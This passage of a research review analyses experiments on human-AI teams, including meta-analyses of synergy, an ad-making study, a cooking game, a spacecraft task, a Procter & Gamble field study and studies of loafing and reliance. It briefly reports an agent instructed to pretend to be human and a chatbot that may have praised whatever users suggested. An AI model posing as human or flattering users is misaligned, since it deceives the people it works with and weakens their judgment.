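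Experimenters have already used imaginary AI, mostly to study expectations. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) falsely told some participants that an AI would watch them through a webcam and choose word puzzles of suitable difficulty. Participants expected to do better, but their error rates did not change significantly. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) reports the same pattern for a computer mouse with supposed AI support. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), however, people who believed an AI was adapting a letter-recognition task did slightly better.

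These participants expected help, whereas a test of loafing must make people think someone else is doing part of the job. Belief in an AI partner could both raise confidence and reduce effort, and the third condition measures only the net effect. Asking people beforehand how well they expect to do would help separate the two. The closest existing experiment to a loafing test is probably the one in *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), which compared people who inspected circuit boards alone with people who received boards that a robot had already inspected.

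The design works best when the person does not need to see the agent's output until the end. Someone who believes a coding agent is at work will expect files to change, and will soon notice if none do. An experimenter could show recorded output, but the person would then have to read and react to it, which reintroduces coordination. People may also start to loaf only after they have seen that an agent is reliable, and the third condition would not measure that loafing.

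In the second condition, the agent does not work entirely alone, because somebody wrote its instructions. If a researcher spends a day perfecting them, the agent's baseline includes human work that an ordinary user would not have done. The fairest comparison gives the agent the brief a typical user would write and counts the time spent writing it.

### What to record

Besides accuracy or quality, a study should record the minutes people spend on the task, elapsed time, computing cost and the severity of errors. Vaccaro and colleagues made a similar request in 2024, after finding that many experiments reported a single measure of accuracy.

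A single score can hide a trade-off between these outcomes. In the example, the team makes 24 errors and the agent alone makes 20, so the agent looks better. Suppose 18 of the agent's errors waste ten minutes each and the other two waste 500 minutes each, for a total of 1,180 minutes. If the person on the team catches those two, and each of the team's 24 errors wastes ten minutes, the team's total is 240 minutes.

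Human minutes and elapsed time can also move in opposite directions. An agent that runs overnight may need only 15 minutes of a person's attention but deliver its result ten hours later, which suits a report due next week but not a website that has just failed. Both should be timed, because people's own estimates of how much faster they work can be wrong.

How good a team looks depends on how much computing or how many people the baselines use. More computing can raise the agent's baseline. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini each question 20 times and took the most common answer. For their human baseline, they took the majority answer of three to five people, which was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 43.5% for a single person.

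Researchers can also compute trace measures, such as initiative entropy, from logs of who did what. These measures describe how a team worked, but researchers still need the outcomes above to tell whether working that way caused any losses.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Vaccaro and colleagues made the first large attempt to pool such experiments, covering studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. They searched for experiments that reported scores for humans alone, AI alone and both together. From 5,126 papers they kept 74, which contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Most of the AI systems were conventional classifiers, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

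The analysis combined different measures using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread (standard deviation) of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is ten points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is called augmentation. They did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07), so they did not achieve synergy.

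Synergy varied with the type of task, averaging −0.27 when people had to decide between options or give a number and +0.19 when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the 370 effect sizes came from creation tasks, and their average was not significantly different from zero, although it was significantly higher than the average for decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that an AI can take over, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

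It also mattered who was better alone. Teams gained 0.46 over the better member when that was the human and lost 0.54 when it was the AI. One experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong shows both outcomes, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | Human | AI | Team | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

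Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Alternatively, the participants may have had little to contribute on the hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time on a task where guessing would get 50%, so even those who judged their own ability very well would mostly have accepted the AI's answer. Training people to judge an AI's reliability would help if the first explanation is right, but would do little if the second is.

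### The October 2026 update

The same researchers have since automated the process. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents search for papers, read them, extract the numbers and update the averages on a schedule. The new analysis covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the old one. By October 26, 2026, the agents had collected 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and included 420 papers after reading the full texts. These papers supplied 1,955 effect sizes.

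| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, g | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 95% interval | 0.53 to 0.74 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy, g | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% interval | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 171 |

The overall pattern is the same, but there is now less evidence on synergy. The 2024 analysis included only experiments that had tested the AI alone, while the update also includes experiments that had not. Only 171 of the update's effect sizes, from 54 experiments, compare a team with its better member. The update's two averages therefore describe different sets of experiments, and subtracting one from the other does not give a valid estimate of how strong the AI was.

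In the 2024 data, average synergy rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from the first half of 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues called a possible sign of progress. The new average of −0.35 does not suggest that this trend continued, though the two collections differ too much to compare directly.

Augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031) were both higher when the human and the AI divided the labor, for example by taking different subtasks. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of this kind, and their results varied greatly with how the work was divided. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback on individual patients before it made its assessment. Together they reached 93% accuracy, against 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, the AI classified the images on which it estimated it would do better than a person,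 and people classified the rest. Together they reached 84% accuracy, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, the experiment with edited summaries, the team did worse than the human alone.

AI also helped people more when it performed better alone than they did. This was mostly the case in decision tasks, since people and AI did about equally well alone on creation tasks. Explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains, and crowdworkers benefited less than other participants.

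### How reliable the averages are

The results vary far more than chance would produce. In the update, sampling error accounts for only about 6% of the variation in synergy. In the 2024 analysis, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1 around their average of −0.23. If they follow a bell curve, about 42% are positive. A direct count is close to this estimate, with 140 of the 315 effects (44%) from decision tasks scored by accuracy above zero.

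The findings about what makes teams better are exploratory because Vaccaro and colleagues tested each characteristic separately and did not correct for the number of tests. With ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%, so the p-value of 0.031 for divided labor and synergy is weak evidence. Studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as having easier tasks or more careful designers. Another reason for caution is that explanations made no significant difference in 2024 but made a clear difference to augmentation in 2026.

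The automated pipeline has had only small audits. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and describe this as a sanity check. A second AI, from a different company, agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full texts. It found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers whose figures it checked. Even if the second AI made no mistakes, finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in almost 10% of all papers.

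Publication takes time, so the AI in these experiments is often old. Riedl and Weidmann's November 2026 paper, for example, uses GPT-4o. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which lengthens the delay. Newer models would not necessarily make synergy more common, because a stronger AI raises the score the team has to beat and leaves fewer errors for the person to correct. The pooled studies also include chatbots and image generators, whose results may not carry over to agents that work through many steps on their own.

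Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks the average loss from −0.35 to −0.20, but the loss is still significant. The figure for augmentation may be too high because smaller experiments showed larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

The comparison itself is also biased against teams, because both analyses compare the team with whichever solo baseline had the higher measured score. Suppose the human, the agent and the team all have true averages of 70, and each measured average has a standard error of two points. The higher of the two solo scores will be about 71.1 on average, because either one can come out high by chance, while the team's will be 70. The team then seems to lose 1.1 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of ten points, that is a g of −0.11, or about a third of the loss in the update.

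The bias is largest when the two solo baselines are equal and almost vanishes when one is ten points ahead. It therefore probably explains part of the average loss, but it cannot explain cases such as the hotel reviews, where the AI led by 18 points. Researchers could avoid the bias by using half of the questions to identify the better member and the other half to compare that member with the team.

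The choice of questions adds further uncertainty. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the 20 logic questions as a sample of the similar questions Bansal and colleagues could have asked, the team's advantage was 4.2 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 9.9. The interval includes zero, so the synergy may not extend beyond the questions tested. The advantage on book and beer reviews remained under this analysis.

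### Judging a particular team

An average loss describes the teams that researchers studied, and some teams clearly do better. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with advice from a conventional algorithm and a language model. They scored 0.534 on the study's performance measure, about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, one pairing a person with the algorithm and the other pairing the language model with it. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of texts about end-of-life care. An estimated 85.4% of ratings were four or higher for AI drafts revised by a physician, compared with 64.6% for texts written by physicians alone and 53.3% for texts written by the AI alone.

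A team that fails to achieve synergy may still be the best available option. If the law requires a physician to make the diagnosis, the AI cannot work alone, so the right test is augmentation, meaning whether the team does better than the physician alone. The team may also have benefits that the experiment did not measure, such as saving time or preventing rare disasters. A loss may be a reason to change how the two work together. Malone said in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that giving up on collaboration would be the wrong lesson to draw from the 2024 results.

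Vaccaro recommends in the same article that companies run randomized experiments comparing people, AI and the combination. To have an 80% chance of detecting the four-point gap between the team and the agent in the worked example, a company would need about 1,700 tasks in each condition. If the team and the agent handled the same tasks, about 600 would be enough. At 20 tasks a month, 600 tasks would take two and a half years, and the agent would probably have been replaced by then.

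## Experiments on coordination and communication between people and AI

A pooled average shows how much teams gain or lose, but not what their members did to cause it. To find that out, researchers have to record the work itself, such as who typed what, who bumped into whom and which idea a pair chose. Most experiments that do this compare a human-agent team with an all-human one, so they provide more evidence about whether an agent can replace a colleague than about synergy.

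### Making advertisements with a person or an agent

In an October 2024 experiment reported in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank with either another person or an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The partners shared a chat window and a workspace where they combined an image with a headline and two short texts. They had 40 minutes to submit as many ads as they could. The agent could chat, edit the text and choose or generate images, but it could not submit an ad. It was instructed to pretend to be human. Participants were told the truth only afterwards, but 94.5% of those who worked with the agent recognized it as an AI.

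People who worked with the agent submitted 5.78 ads each, 50% more than the 3.85 per person in human pairs. But human pairs submitted 7.62 ads in total, so replacing one person with the agent cut the pair's output by 24%.

The figure that matters depends on which resource is scarce. Each participant received $9, so an ad cost $2.36 in basic pay when two people made it and $1.56 when one person made it with an agent. Two people each working with an agent would have submitted about 11.6 ads in total, compared with 7.62 for two people working together.

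Neither figure shows whether the agent helped, because nobody in the experiment worked alone. If a lone person would have submitted five ads, the agent added 0.78, while two people working together lost 2.38 of the ten they could have made separately. More than half of the agent's apparent advantage would then come from the human pairs' process loss. If a lone person would have submitted six ads, the agent reduced its partner's output. The human pairs also had an extra step, since both members had to confirm each submission. Ju and Aral acknowledge the missing solo condition and point to earlier studies in which AI tools made individuals more productive, but those studies used other tasks.

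### More messages and fewer edits

People paired with an agent sent 62% more messages and made 62% fewer direct edits to the text than people paired with another person. The agent wrote 58% of the text in these pairs. Ju and Aral describe this as 17% more delegation, because the average partner in a human pair writes 50% by definition.

The share of messages about the task was 25% higher with the agent, and the share of social and emotional messages was 18% lower. Since the total number of messages rose by 62%, people still sent about a third more social and emotional messages (1.62 × 0.82 = 1.33), along with roughly twice as many about the task (1.62 × 1.25 = 2.03). The agent was instructed to write informally and keep its partner engaged, which may have encouraged small talk.

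More messages add communication overhead, but they are a process loss only if the team produces less than it could have. Here, many of the messages replaced manual work. For example, one participant asked for a picture of a professional-looking person at a desk, and the agent generated it. On average, people working with the agent sent 13 more messages and made about 1,000 fewer text edits than they would have with a human partner. An edit could be as small as a keystroke, and people also had to type the messages, so the net reduction in typing was smaller than the drop in edits. Despite the extra messages, people working with the agent each submitted more ads than people in human pairs.

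Some of the messages may have been unnecessary. The agent's instructions forbade it to act without consulting its partner, so every edit had to pass an approval gate, a point at which an agent's action takes effect only after a designated person or agent accepts it. An agent that drafted a whole ad and then waited for corrections might have needed fewer messages.

Ju and Aral also conclude that task-oriented messages make people more productive with an agent, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They estimate that moving from no task-oriented messages to only task-oriented messages is associated with 4.2 fewer ads per person in human pairs and about 0.5 more with an agent. They present the difference of 4.7 between these estimates as the improvement in human-agent pairs, but the improvement is only about half an ad. The experiment also did not assign people a style of writing, so pairs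 that were already doing well may have had more time to chat.

### Better text, weaker images and similar results

Other participants rated the ads on a seven-point scale. Text from the human-agent pairs scored 0.33 points higher and images 0.13 points lower. Raters were about equally likely to say they would click on either group's ads. Unfinished ads may explain part of the difference in text ratings, because raters judged whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging", and completion rates for the three text fields were 15 to 17 percentage points higher among people who worked with the agent.

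The human-agent pairs also produced more uniform texts. Ju and Aral converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured its distance from its group's average. The distance was nearly a third smaller for human-agent pairs. This matters little to a client who needs one good ad, but a client who wants many different ads gets less from each additional pair.

In early 2025, the researchers ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times. Ads from the two kinds of pair did not differ significantly in click rate, cost per click or how long people read the report afterwards. Ads with better text tended to have higher click rates, and ads with better images tended to have lower costs per click, so Ju and Aral argue that the strengths of the two kinds of pair offset each other.

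A simpler explanation is that the differences in quality were too small to matter. By the paper's estimates, a gain of 0.33 points in text quality adds about 0.002 percentage points to a click rate of 0.15%, and a loss of 0.13 points in image quality adds four cents to a cost per click of more than $11. The comparisons of click rate and cost also hold rated quality constant, so they do not directly test the overall difference between the ads.

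### Replacing a player with a stronger machine

People making ads could read what the agent had written before reacting, but a fast video game leaves no time for that. *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025) tested what happens when an automated player replaces a person in a game where players fetch ingredients for a recipe. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2019), where economists register trials in advance, dates the experiment to between October 2019 and February 2020, well before ChatGPT.

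The researchers had two teams of two play a game on one screen. Each player had to work with a partner and avoid colliding with the other team. 110 teams played 12 rounds. After the sixth round, some teams swapped one member for the game's built-in automated player. The registered design also included teams that received a new human member and teams that stayed the same.

Kogut gave the main figures in a 2024 Harvard Business Review interview, *When AI Teammates Come on Board*. Playing individually, the machine collected 7.5 ingredients per round and people collected 6.4. Only 3% of people outperformed it. Yet in the first round after the swap, teams with the machine collected 8% fewer ingredients than unchanged teams. The gap was half as large over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last round. Over all six rounds, teams with the machine collected three fewer ingredients, a difference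 of about 4%.

These figures understate the process loss because the new member was better than the one it replaced. If individual scores simply add up, the swap raised a team's potential by 8.6%, from 12.8 ingredients to 13.9, and a team that coordinated as well as before would have outscored an unchanged team by the same percentage. Teams with the machine fell about 15% short of that level in the first round (0.92/1.086 = 0.85) and about 8% short in the last, when they had only caught up with the unchanged teams. This estimate assumes that the kitchen had enough room and ingredients for faster players to keep their lead.

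Poor coordination explains only part of the loss. According to Columbia Business School, where Kogut teaches, people became worse at anticipating each other's movements and bumped into teammates more often. They also made less effort. The all-human team in the same firm also collected less in the first round after the swap. Kogut told Harvard Business Review that these neighboring teams contributed equally to their firms' decline, so a company that measured only the team with the machine would have missed half of the initial loss.

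Any newcomer disrupts a team's habits, but Kogut reports that only the machine's arrival also disturbed the neighbors. Low- and medium-skill teams suffered most, while teams with the best players collected slightly more than before. Kogut recommends that companies start by pairing AI with their most skilled workers. That may be good advice, but a game with one-minute rounds is weak evidence for it. The average gap had also closed after about six minutes of play, so weaker teams may only need more practice.

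### Steering a spacecraft with a supposed AI

Practice did not close the gap in Qin, Lee and Sajda's (2025) experiment, *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*. Teams of three steered a virtual spacecraft through shrinking rings. One member controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third the speed, and each had a different view. Hitting or missing a ring ended the attempt, so the task was conjunctive, meaning that one member's mistake stopped the whole team.

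Ten teams had three people. In another 12 teams, a teammate called Alice controlled the speed. The researchers introduced Alice as a state-of-the-art AI, but she was an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke through a voice changer.

Teams with Alice passed far fewer rings than human teams. The reported test statistic implies a very large gap, about two standard deviations. Both kinds of team did about equally well on the widest rings, but the human teams did better on the narrower ones. All teams returned for second and third sessions on other days. The gap was not significant in the first session but became significant in the later two, even though people trusted Alice more each time.

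The people who steered alongside Alice pressed their controls more often than their counterparts in human teams, although Alice pressed hers about as often as a human speed pilot. Qin and colleagues suggest that these people were overcompensating for what they saw as Alice's shortcomings. Teams with Alice also talked less, but that cannot be the main reason for their poor results, because the gap with human teams was about as clear in trials where nobody was allowed to speak.

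The paper's title attributes the result to people's perception of the AI, but the design cannot separate the effect of Alice's label from the effect of her behavior. She was an expert among beginners, and she used a keyboard and a flat monitor while her teammates wore headsets. An expert might fly at a speed that leaves beginners too little time to steer, and a count of her key presses would not reveal this. If so, the extra corrections could be a sensible response to how she flew.

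The human teams and the teams with Alice also took part in separate phases of the study. The final analysis excluded 13 of the 23 human teams because of missed sessions or technical faults, but only one of the 13 teams with Alice. The remaining human teams may have been unusually committed.

To isolate the effect of the AI label, researchers could give every team the same expert with the same equipment and tell only half the teams that the expert is an AI. This would follow the logic of the pseudogroup experiments on shouting. Ju and Aral's study also doesn't isolate the label's effect. People who recognized the agent as an AI sent it more messages and delegated more, but this may be because people who use AI often are better at recognizing it and also work with it differently.

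### Individuals and pairs at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026) reports a field experiment on the effects of working with a teammate and with AI. In mid-2024, 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chatbot running on GPT-4 or, in the last workshop, GPT-4o. Each pair had one research specialist and one commercial specialist. Experts scored the proposals without knowing who had written them or how.

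The table gives average quality, in standard deviations relative to people who worked alone without AI, and the share of proposals that ranked in the top tenth.

| | Proposals | Quality | In the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| Person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Adding a colleague improved the work by 0.24 standard deviations for people without AI but only 0.02 for people with it. AI improved the work of pairs by 0.15 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The paper cites Steiner because each additional team member seems to add less while making coordination harder.

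Pairs with AI stood out only at the very top, with 15.0% of their proposals in the top tenth, compared with 7.7% for individuals with AI. But a pair uses two people to write one proposal. If two people each worked separately with AI, the chance that at least one of their two proposals reached the top tenth would be 1 − (1 − 0.077)² = 14.8%, almost the same as for a pair. Without AI, the same calculation gives 11.3% for two separate people, compared with 9.5% for a pair. On this measure, working together brought no gain with or without AI, although the paper takes the pairs' result as a sign that teamwork and AI are especially powerful together.

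When two people work separately, the company has two proposals to read, and someone has to recognize the better one. AI made that harder by making proposals longer. Those written by individuals grew from about 380 words to about 890.

Participants also had trouble choosing their best idea. Each person or pair came up with five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for participants with AI and 20% for picking at random. As in any disjunctive task, participants had to recognize the best answer as well as produce it. People may have judged the AI's ideas less well because they had not thought them through, or because the chatbot praised whatever they suggested. Participants with AI still picked better ideas on average, because AI had improved all five.

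Experience mattered less than in the video game. Among employees who rarely develop products, working with a similarly inexperienced colleague improved proposals by 0.02 standard deviations, while AI improved them by 0.32. Among employees who regularly develop products, a colleague improved proposals by 0.31 and AI by 0.43. The chatbot could supply some of the knowledge that inexperienced employees lacked, but the game's automated player could not teach weak players how to avoid interfering with it.

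Warwick Business School's *AI-Team* reports that pairs of people took slightly longer than individuals, so each pair's proposal required more than twice as much total working time. People with AI finished eight to ten minutes sooner than those without.

All these gains are augmentation, because the baseline is a person without AI. The researchers never had the chatbot write a proposal by itself. If it had scored +0.2 alone, a person with AI would have achieved synergy of 0.17. If it had scored +0.5, the person would have made its work worse by 0.13. The second case is plausible, since the AI wrote more than three quarters of the sentences in many final proposals. But the employees knew their markets and could put that knowledge into their prompts. The experts could easily have scored some proposals from the chatbot alone, once somebody had decided how much of this knowledge to give it.

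The missing condition also makes it hard to tell what role the AI played. Pairs gained only about 40% as much from the AI as individuals did, so the paper suggests that about 60% of the benefit to individuals came from the AI doing what a colleague would have done. It calls this estimate indicative. Pairs might also have gained less because they had trouble sharing a chatbot, for instance if only one of the two was sharing a screen.

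### Acting at the same moment and taking turns

AI seems to help with documents and do harm in games largely because researchers measure the results differently in the two settings. The next table shows what happened when an AI, or a supposed AI, took one person's place in a team.

| Experiment | Team's total result | Result per human member |
|---|---|---|
| Ju and Aral, ads | 24% fewer | 50% more |
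| Dell'Acqua and colleagues, ingredients | 4% fewer | about 92% more |
| Qin and colleagues, rings | significantly fewer | not comparable |
| *The Cybernetic Teammate*, proposals | one, of similar quality | one per person instead of one per two |

In the video game, a team with one human collected 96% as much as a team with two. Output per human, the measure Ju and Aral use for ads, was therefore nearly twice as high. The game result looks like a failure and the ad result looks like a success mainly because the game study compared whole teams, while Ju and Aral divided output by the number of people.

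People still behaved differently in the two kinds of work. They corrected more and talked less alongside Alice, but edited less and wrote more with the ad agent. This fits how the tasks differ. In the game and the spacecraft, each member had to act before seeing what the others would do, and nobody could take back a collision, so a partner's individual skill was of little use if the others could not predict its movements. A draft stays on the screen, so a person can read it, reject it or ask for another version without having to predict what the agent will do.

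The partners also differed. The game's automated player could not discuss a plan, Alice was a person, and only the ads and proposals involved a language model. The contrast could therefore reflect the kind of partner as much as the kind of task. An experiment would have to use the same agent for both kinds of task to separate these explanations.

Office work can require prediction too. If a developer and a coding agent edit the same file at the same time, each can overwrite work the other relies on. Taking turns or working on separate files removes the need to predict each other's edits, but can leave one of them waiting.

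### Older models and short sessions

None of these experiments tested an agent like those in use at the end of 2026. The language models date from 2024 or earlier, and the weaker images in the ads may reflect the image tools of that time. The ad agent could also act every ten seconds, so its partner rarely had to wait. Current coding agents can work for an hour before they need human input, which causes the waiting and scattered attention that their users describe.

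A more capable agent would also make it important to compare pairs with an agent working alone. The ad agent could not submit its own work, and nobody tested what it could produce unaided. An agent that can make and submit ads without help might outproduce both kinds of pair. Including a person would then be worthwhile only if their instructions or choices improved the ads enough, which can't be determined from data on pairs that share every step.

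The longest collaboration lasted three sessions. Over months, people might learn an agent's habits, as the game players seem to have done within six rounds, or they might stop checking its work. A new version of the agent could undo what they had learned. The game suggests that a more skilled agent would not prevent this disruption, since the automated player was better than almost everyone it played with and still made their teams worse at first.

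## Experiments on effort and attention when an AI shares the work

Suppose an agent fills in 50 insurance forms, an employee approves all of them within ten minutes, and one turns out to contain a wrong date. The employee may have loafed, skimming the forms to save effort and leaving the agent or a colleague to catch any mistakes. Or the employee may have looked at every date without noticing the wrong one, which is a failure of attention. Or the agent may make so few mistakes that ten minutes was the right amount of time to spend. In that case the employee relied on the agent reasonably, because the time saved on the other forms outweighs an occasional wrong date.

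### Telling the explanations apart

The approval record looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the conditions and see how people respond. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| | Checking time, compared with working alone | If errors become costlier for the team | If others can see who missed an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loafing | falls | changes little, unless the person bears the cost | people check more |
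| Failing attention | may stay the same | people try harder but still miss errors | people try harder but still miss errors |
| Reasonable reliance | falls | people check more | changes little |

Even a large effect can be hard to interpret. Lijo discusses an experiment in which consultants used a language model on a task just beyond its abilities. They finished faster than consultants without the model but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much. But mistakes in an experiment probably had few consequences for them, so even people who knew exactly how often the model failed might have done little checking. Varying the stakes, or telling participants the error rate, could separate these explanations.

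Relying on an AI is harder to justify when nobody knows its error rate. In Lijo's worked example, underestimating the error rate tenfold wastes almost five times as much time as overestimating it tenfold. Someone unsure of the rate should therefore lean towards checking too much.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

In a 2023 experiment by Cymek and colleagues, 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The software blurred everything except a small square around the mouse pointer, which let it record how much of each board people looked at and for how long. One group worked alone. The other received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly marked the defects. The robot's movements were only for show, and the researchers had chosen the marks in advance. The marks covered all 72 defects in the first three quarters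 of the pictures, but only 19 of the 24 in the last quarter.

The groups did not differ significantly in effort. Both uncovered about 90% of each board and sped up from about 19 seconds per picture to 11. But people who followed the robot found an average of 3.30 of the five unmarked defects, compared with 4.23 for people working alone.

Cymek and colleagues suggest that people kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed. They cite an experiment in which people working with an automated assistant opened information that would have exposed an error, but missed the error and did not know what the information had been. In another study, most pilots looked at the display showing their aircraft's flight mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. The spacecraft experiment by Qin and colleagues also suggests that activity is a poor measure of attention.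 People who flew with the supposed AI pressed their controls more often but were less engaged.

Rarity and lack of practice could also explain the difference, without any change in motivation. By the last quarter, people working alone had faced 72 defects that they had to find themselves, while people following the robot had faced none. Searchers who rarely find a target become more likely to miss the next one, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. A third group, working alone on boards with almost no defects, would show how much of the difference comes from these factors.

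The evidence is also weak. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to be one-sided, since the test statistic corresponds to about 0.07 in a two-sided test. The two groups of students signed up for separately advertised studies, only one of which mentioned a robot, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Even with the lapse in attention, each pair missed on average only 1.7 of the 96 defects, assuming people kept all the robot's correct marks. The robot alone missed five, and a person alone missed about 19. If people in pairs had been as attentive as those working alone, each pair would have missed only 0.8. Lower attention therefore roughly doubled the number of missed defects but did not prevent synergy in detection. The human check took about 75 minutes and found 3.3 extra defects, or one every 23 minutes, which is worth the time for a pacemaker but probably not for a toy.

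### When a second human inspector slackens

Research on pairs of people helps show when a second check loses its value. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), participants searched for the letter E in noisy pictures made to resemble mammograms. Only one picture in ten contained it.

In the first experiment, some of the 60 participants worked alone and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. Second inspectors could not see their partner's marks. The participants showed no sign of loafing, as all three groups spent about the same time, searched about the same area and found similar numbers of targets.

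In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors did see marks, supposedly from a partner who turned out to be very reliable. They spent 7.0 seconds per picture, first inspectors spent 8.9, and people working alone spent 7.6. Neither first nor second inspectors differed significantly from people working alone, so the gap between the two groups is not good evidence of loafing. About two thirds of it arose because first inspectors, who knew that someone would see their marks, took longer than people working alone. When the marks stopped in the last quarter, second inspectors found 3.05 of nine targets and people working alone found 3.21, also not a significant difference.

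Some earlier studies that Cymek reviews did find loafing. In one, people checked product quality in a simulated chemical plant alongside two other tasks. Those who could see a reliable colleague's verdicts checked much less and missed more faults, while those who could not see the verdicts checked as much as people working alone. In a study of document checking, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one.

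Loafing therefore seems most likely when the second checker can see the first result, has learned to expect it to be right, and has other work to do. People who review a good agent's output are usually in this position. Better agents could make the problem worse, because people keep checking a partner that often makes mistakes.

### Why two checks are not twice as safe

If two inspectors work independently and each finds 70% of defects, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If the second relies on the first and finds only 30% of the defects the first missed, the pair misses 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%. If the second accepts every picture the first left unmarked, the pair misses 30%, the same as one inspector alone. In one study that Cymek cites, two people monitoring an automated chemical plant did not, between them, check a significantly larger share of its decisions than one person working alone.

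Both members of a pair can also miss the same defects when they try hard, because some defects are hard for everyone to find. A second agent reviewing the first agent's work may therefore miss what the first missed, particularly if the two are copies.

Cymek's pairs kept most of the benefit of a second check. In the first experiment, they found 71% of targets, compared with 40% for people working alone and about 64% for two independent people of the same ability. However, Cymek formed the pairs by combining the results of people whose computers were not connected, and second inspectors in the other experiment saw scripted marks instead of their partner's. The scores therefore can't show what happens when someone receives work containing a real partner's mistakes.

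### Effort with generative AI

The clearest case of people choosing to work less comes from a study of illustrators. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) asked 219 professionals and students to draw two pictures, each within 150 minutes, and offered cash prizes for the best. For the second picture, 168 of the participants could use an image generator. Experts rated snapshots of the work taken every 15 minutes.

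Access to AI cut working time by an average of 24 minutes. Final quality rose slightly, but the increase was not significant. With AI, the pictures were as good after 15 minutes as they were after an hour without it, but then improved slowly. People tended to stop once progress slowed, in much the same way with and without AI.

Chen and colleagues call this a loss of motivation, but it looks more like a reasonable response to a useful tool than like loafing. The illustrators seem to have been as willing as before to work for a given improvement, but an extra quarter of an hour improved the picture less. Among those who used AI, 36% did worse than on their first picture, and most of these had also worked for less time. Some would have done worse by chance, since the two pictures had different subjects.

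Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* describes an experiment that comes closer to the pseudogroups of the shouting studies, because it changed only what people believed. In the United States and the Netherlands, 3,628 people rated three slogans that encouraged drinking water. Half believed a marketing professional had written the slogans, and half believed AI software had. Everyone could then suggest their own slogan, and about 26% did. The AI label lowered this share by 3.4 percentage points, or about 13% of the baseline.

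People also rated the slogans lower when they thought AI had written them, so they apparently didn't hold back because they thought AI was better at the job. The AI label may have made the work feel less worthwhile, although the measured drop in meaning was small. Because the experiment had no shared score and no group that saw no slogans, it shows only that people were less willing to volunteer and can't establish that they would put less effort into a joint task.

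Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people scrutinize an AI's answers. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning questions. Some could consult a chatbot, but they did not know that the researchers had set it to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher with the chatbot than without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

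These two figures alone don't show that people were wrong to rely on the chatbot. If it is right with probability p, access to it raises average accuracy when 25p > 15(1 − p), that is, when p is above 37.5%. The third experiment provides better evidence of poor scrutiny. Paying people for each correct answer and giving them feedback only partly reduced the problem. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer, and people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it, even when they are paid for being correct.

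### Going back to working alone

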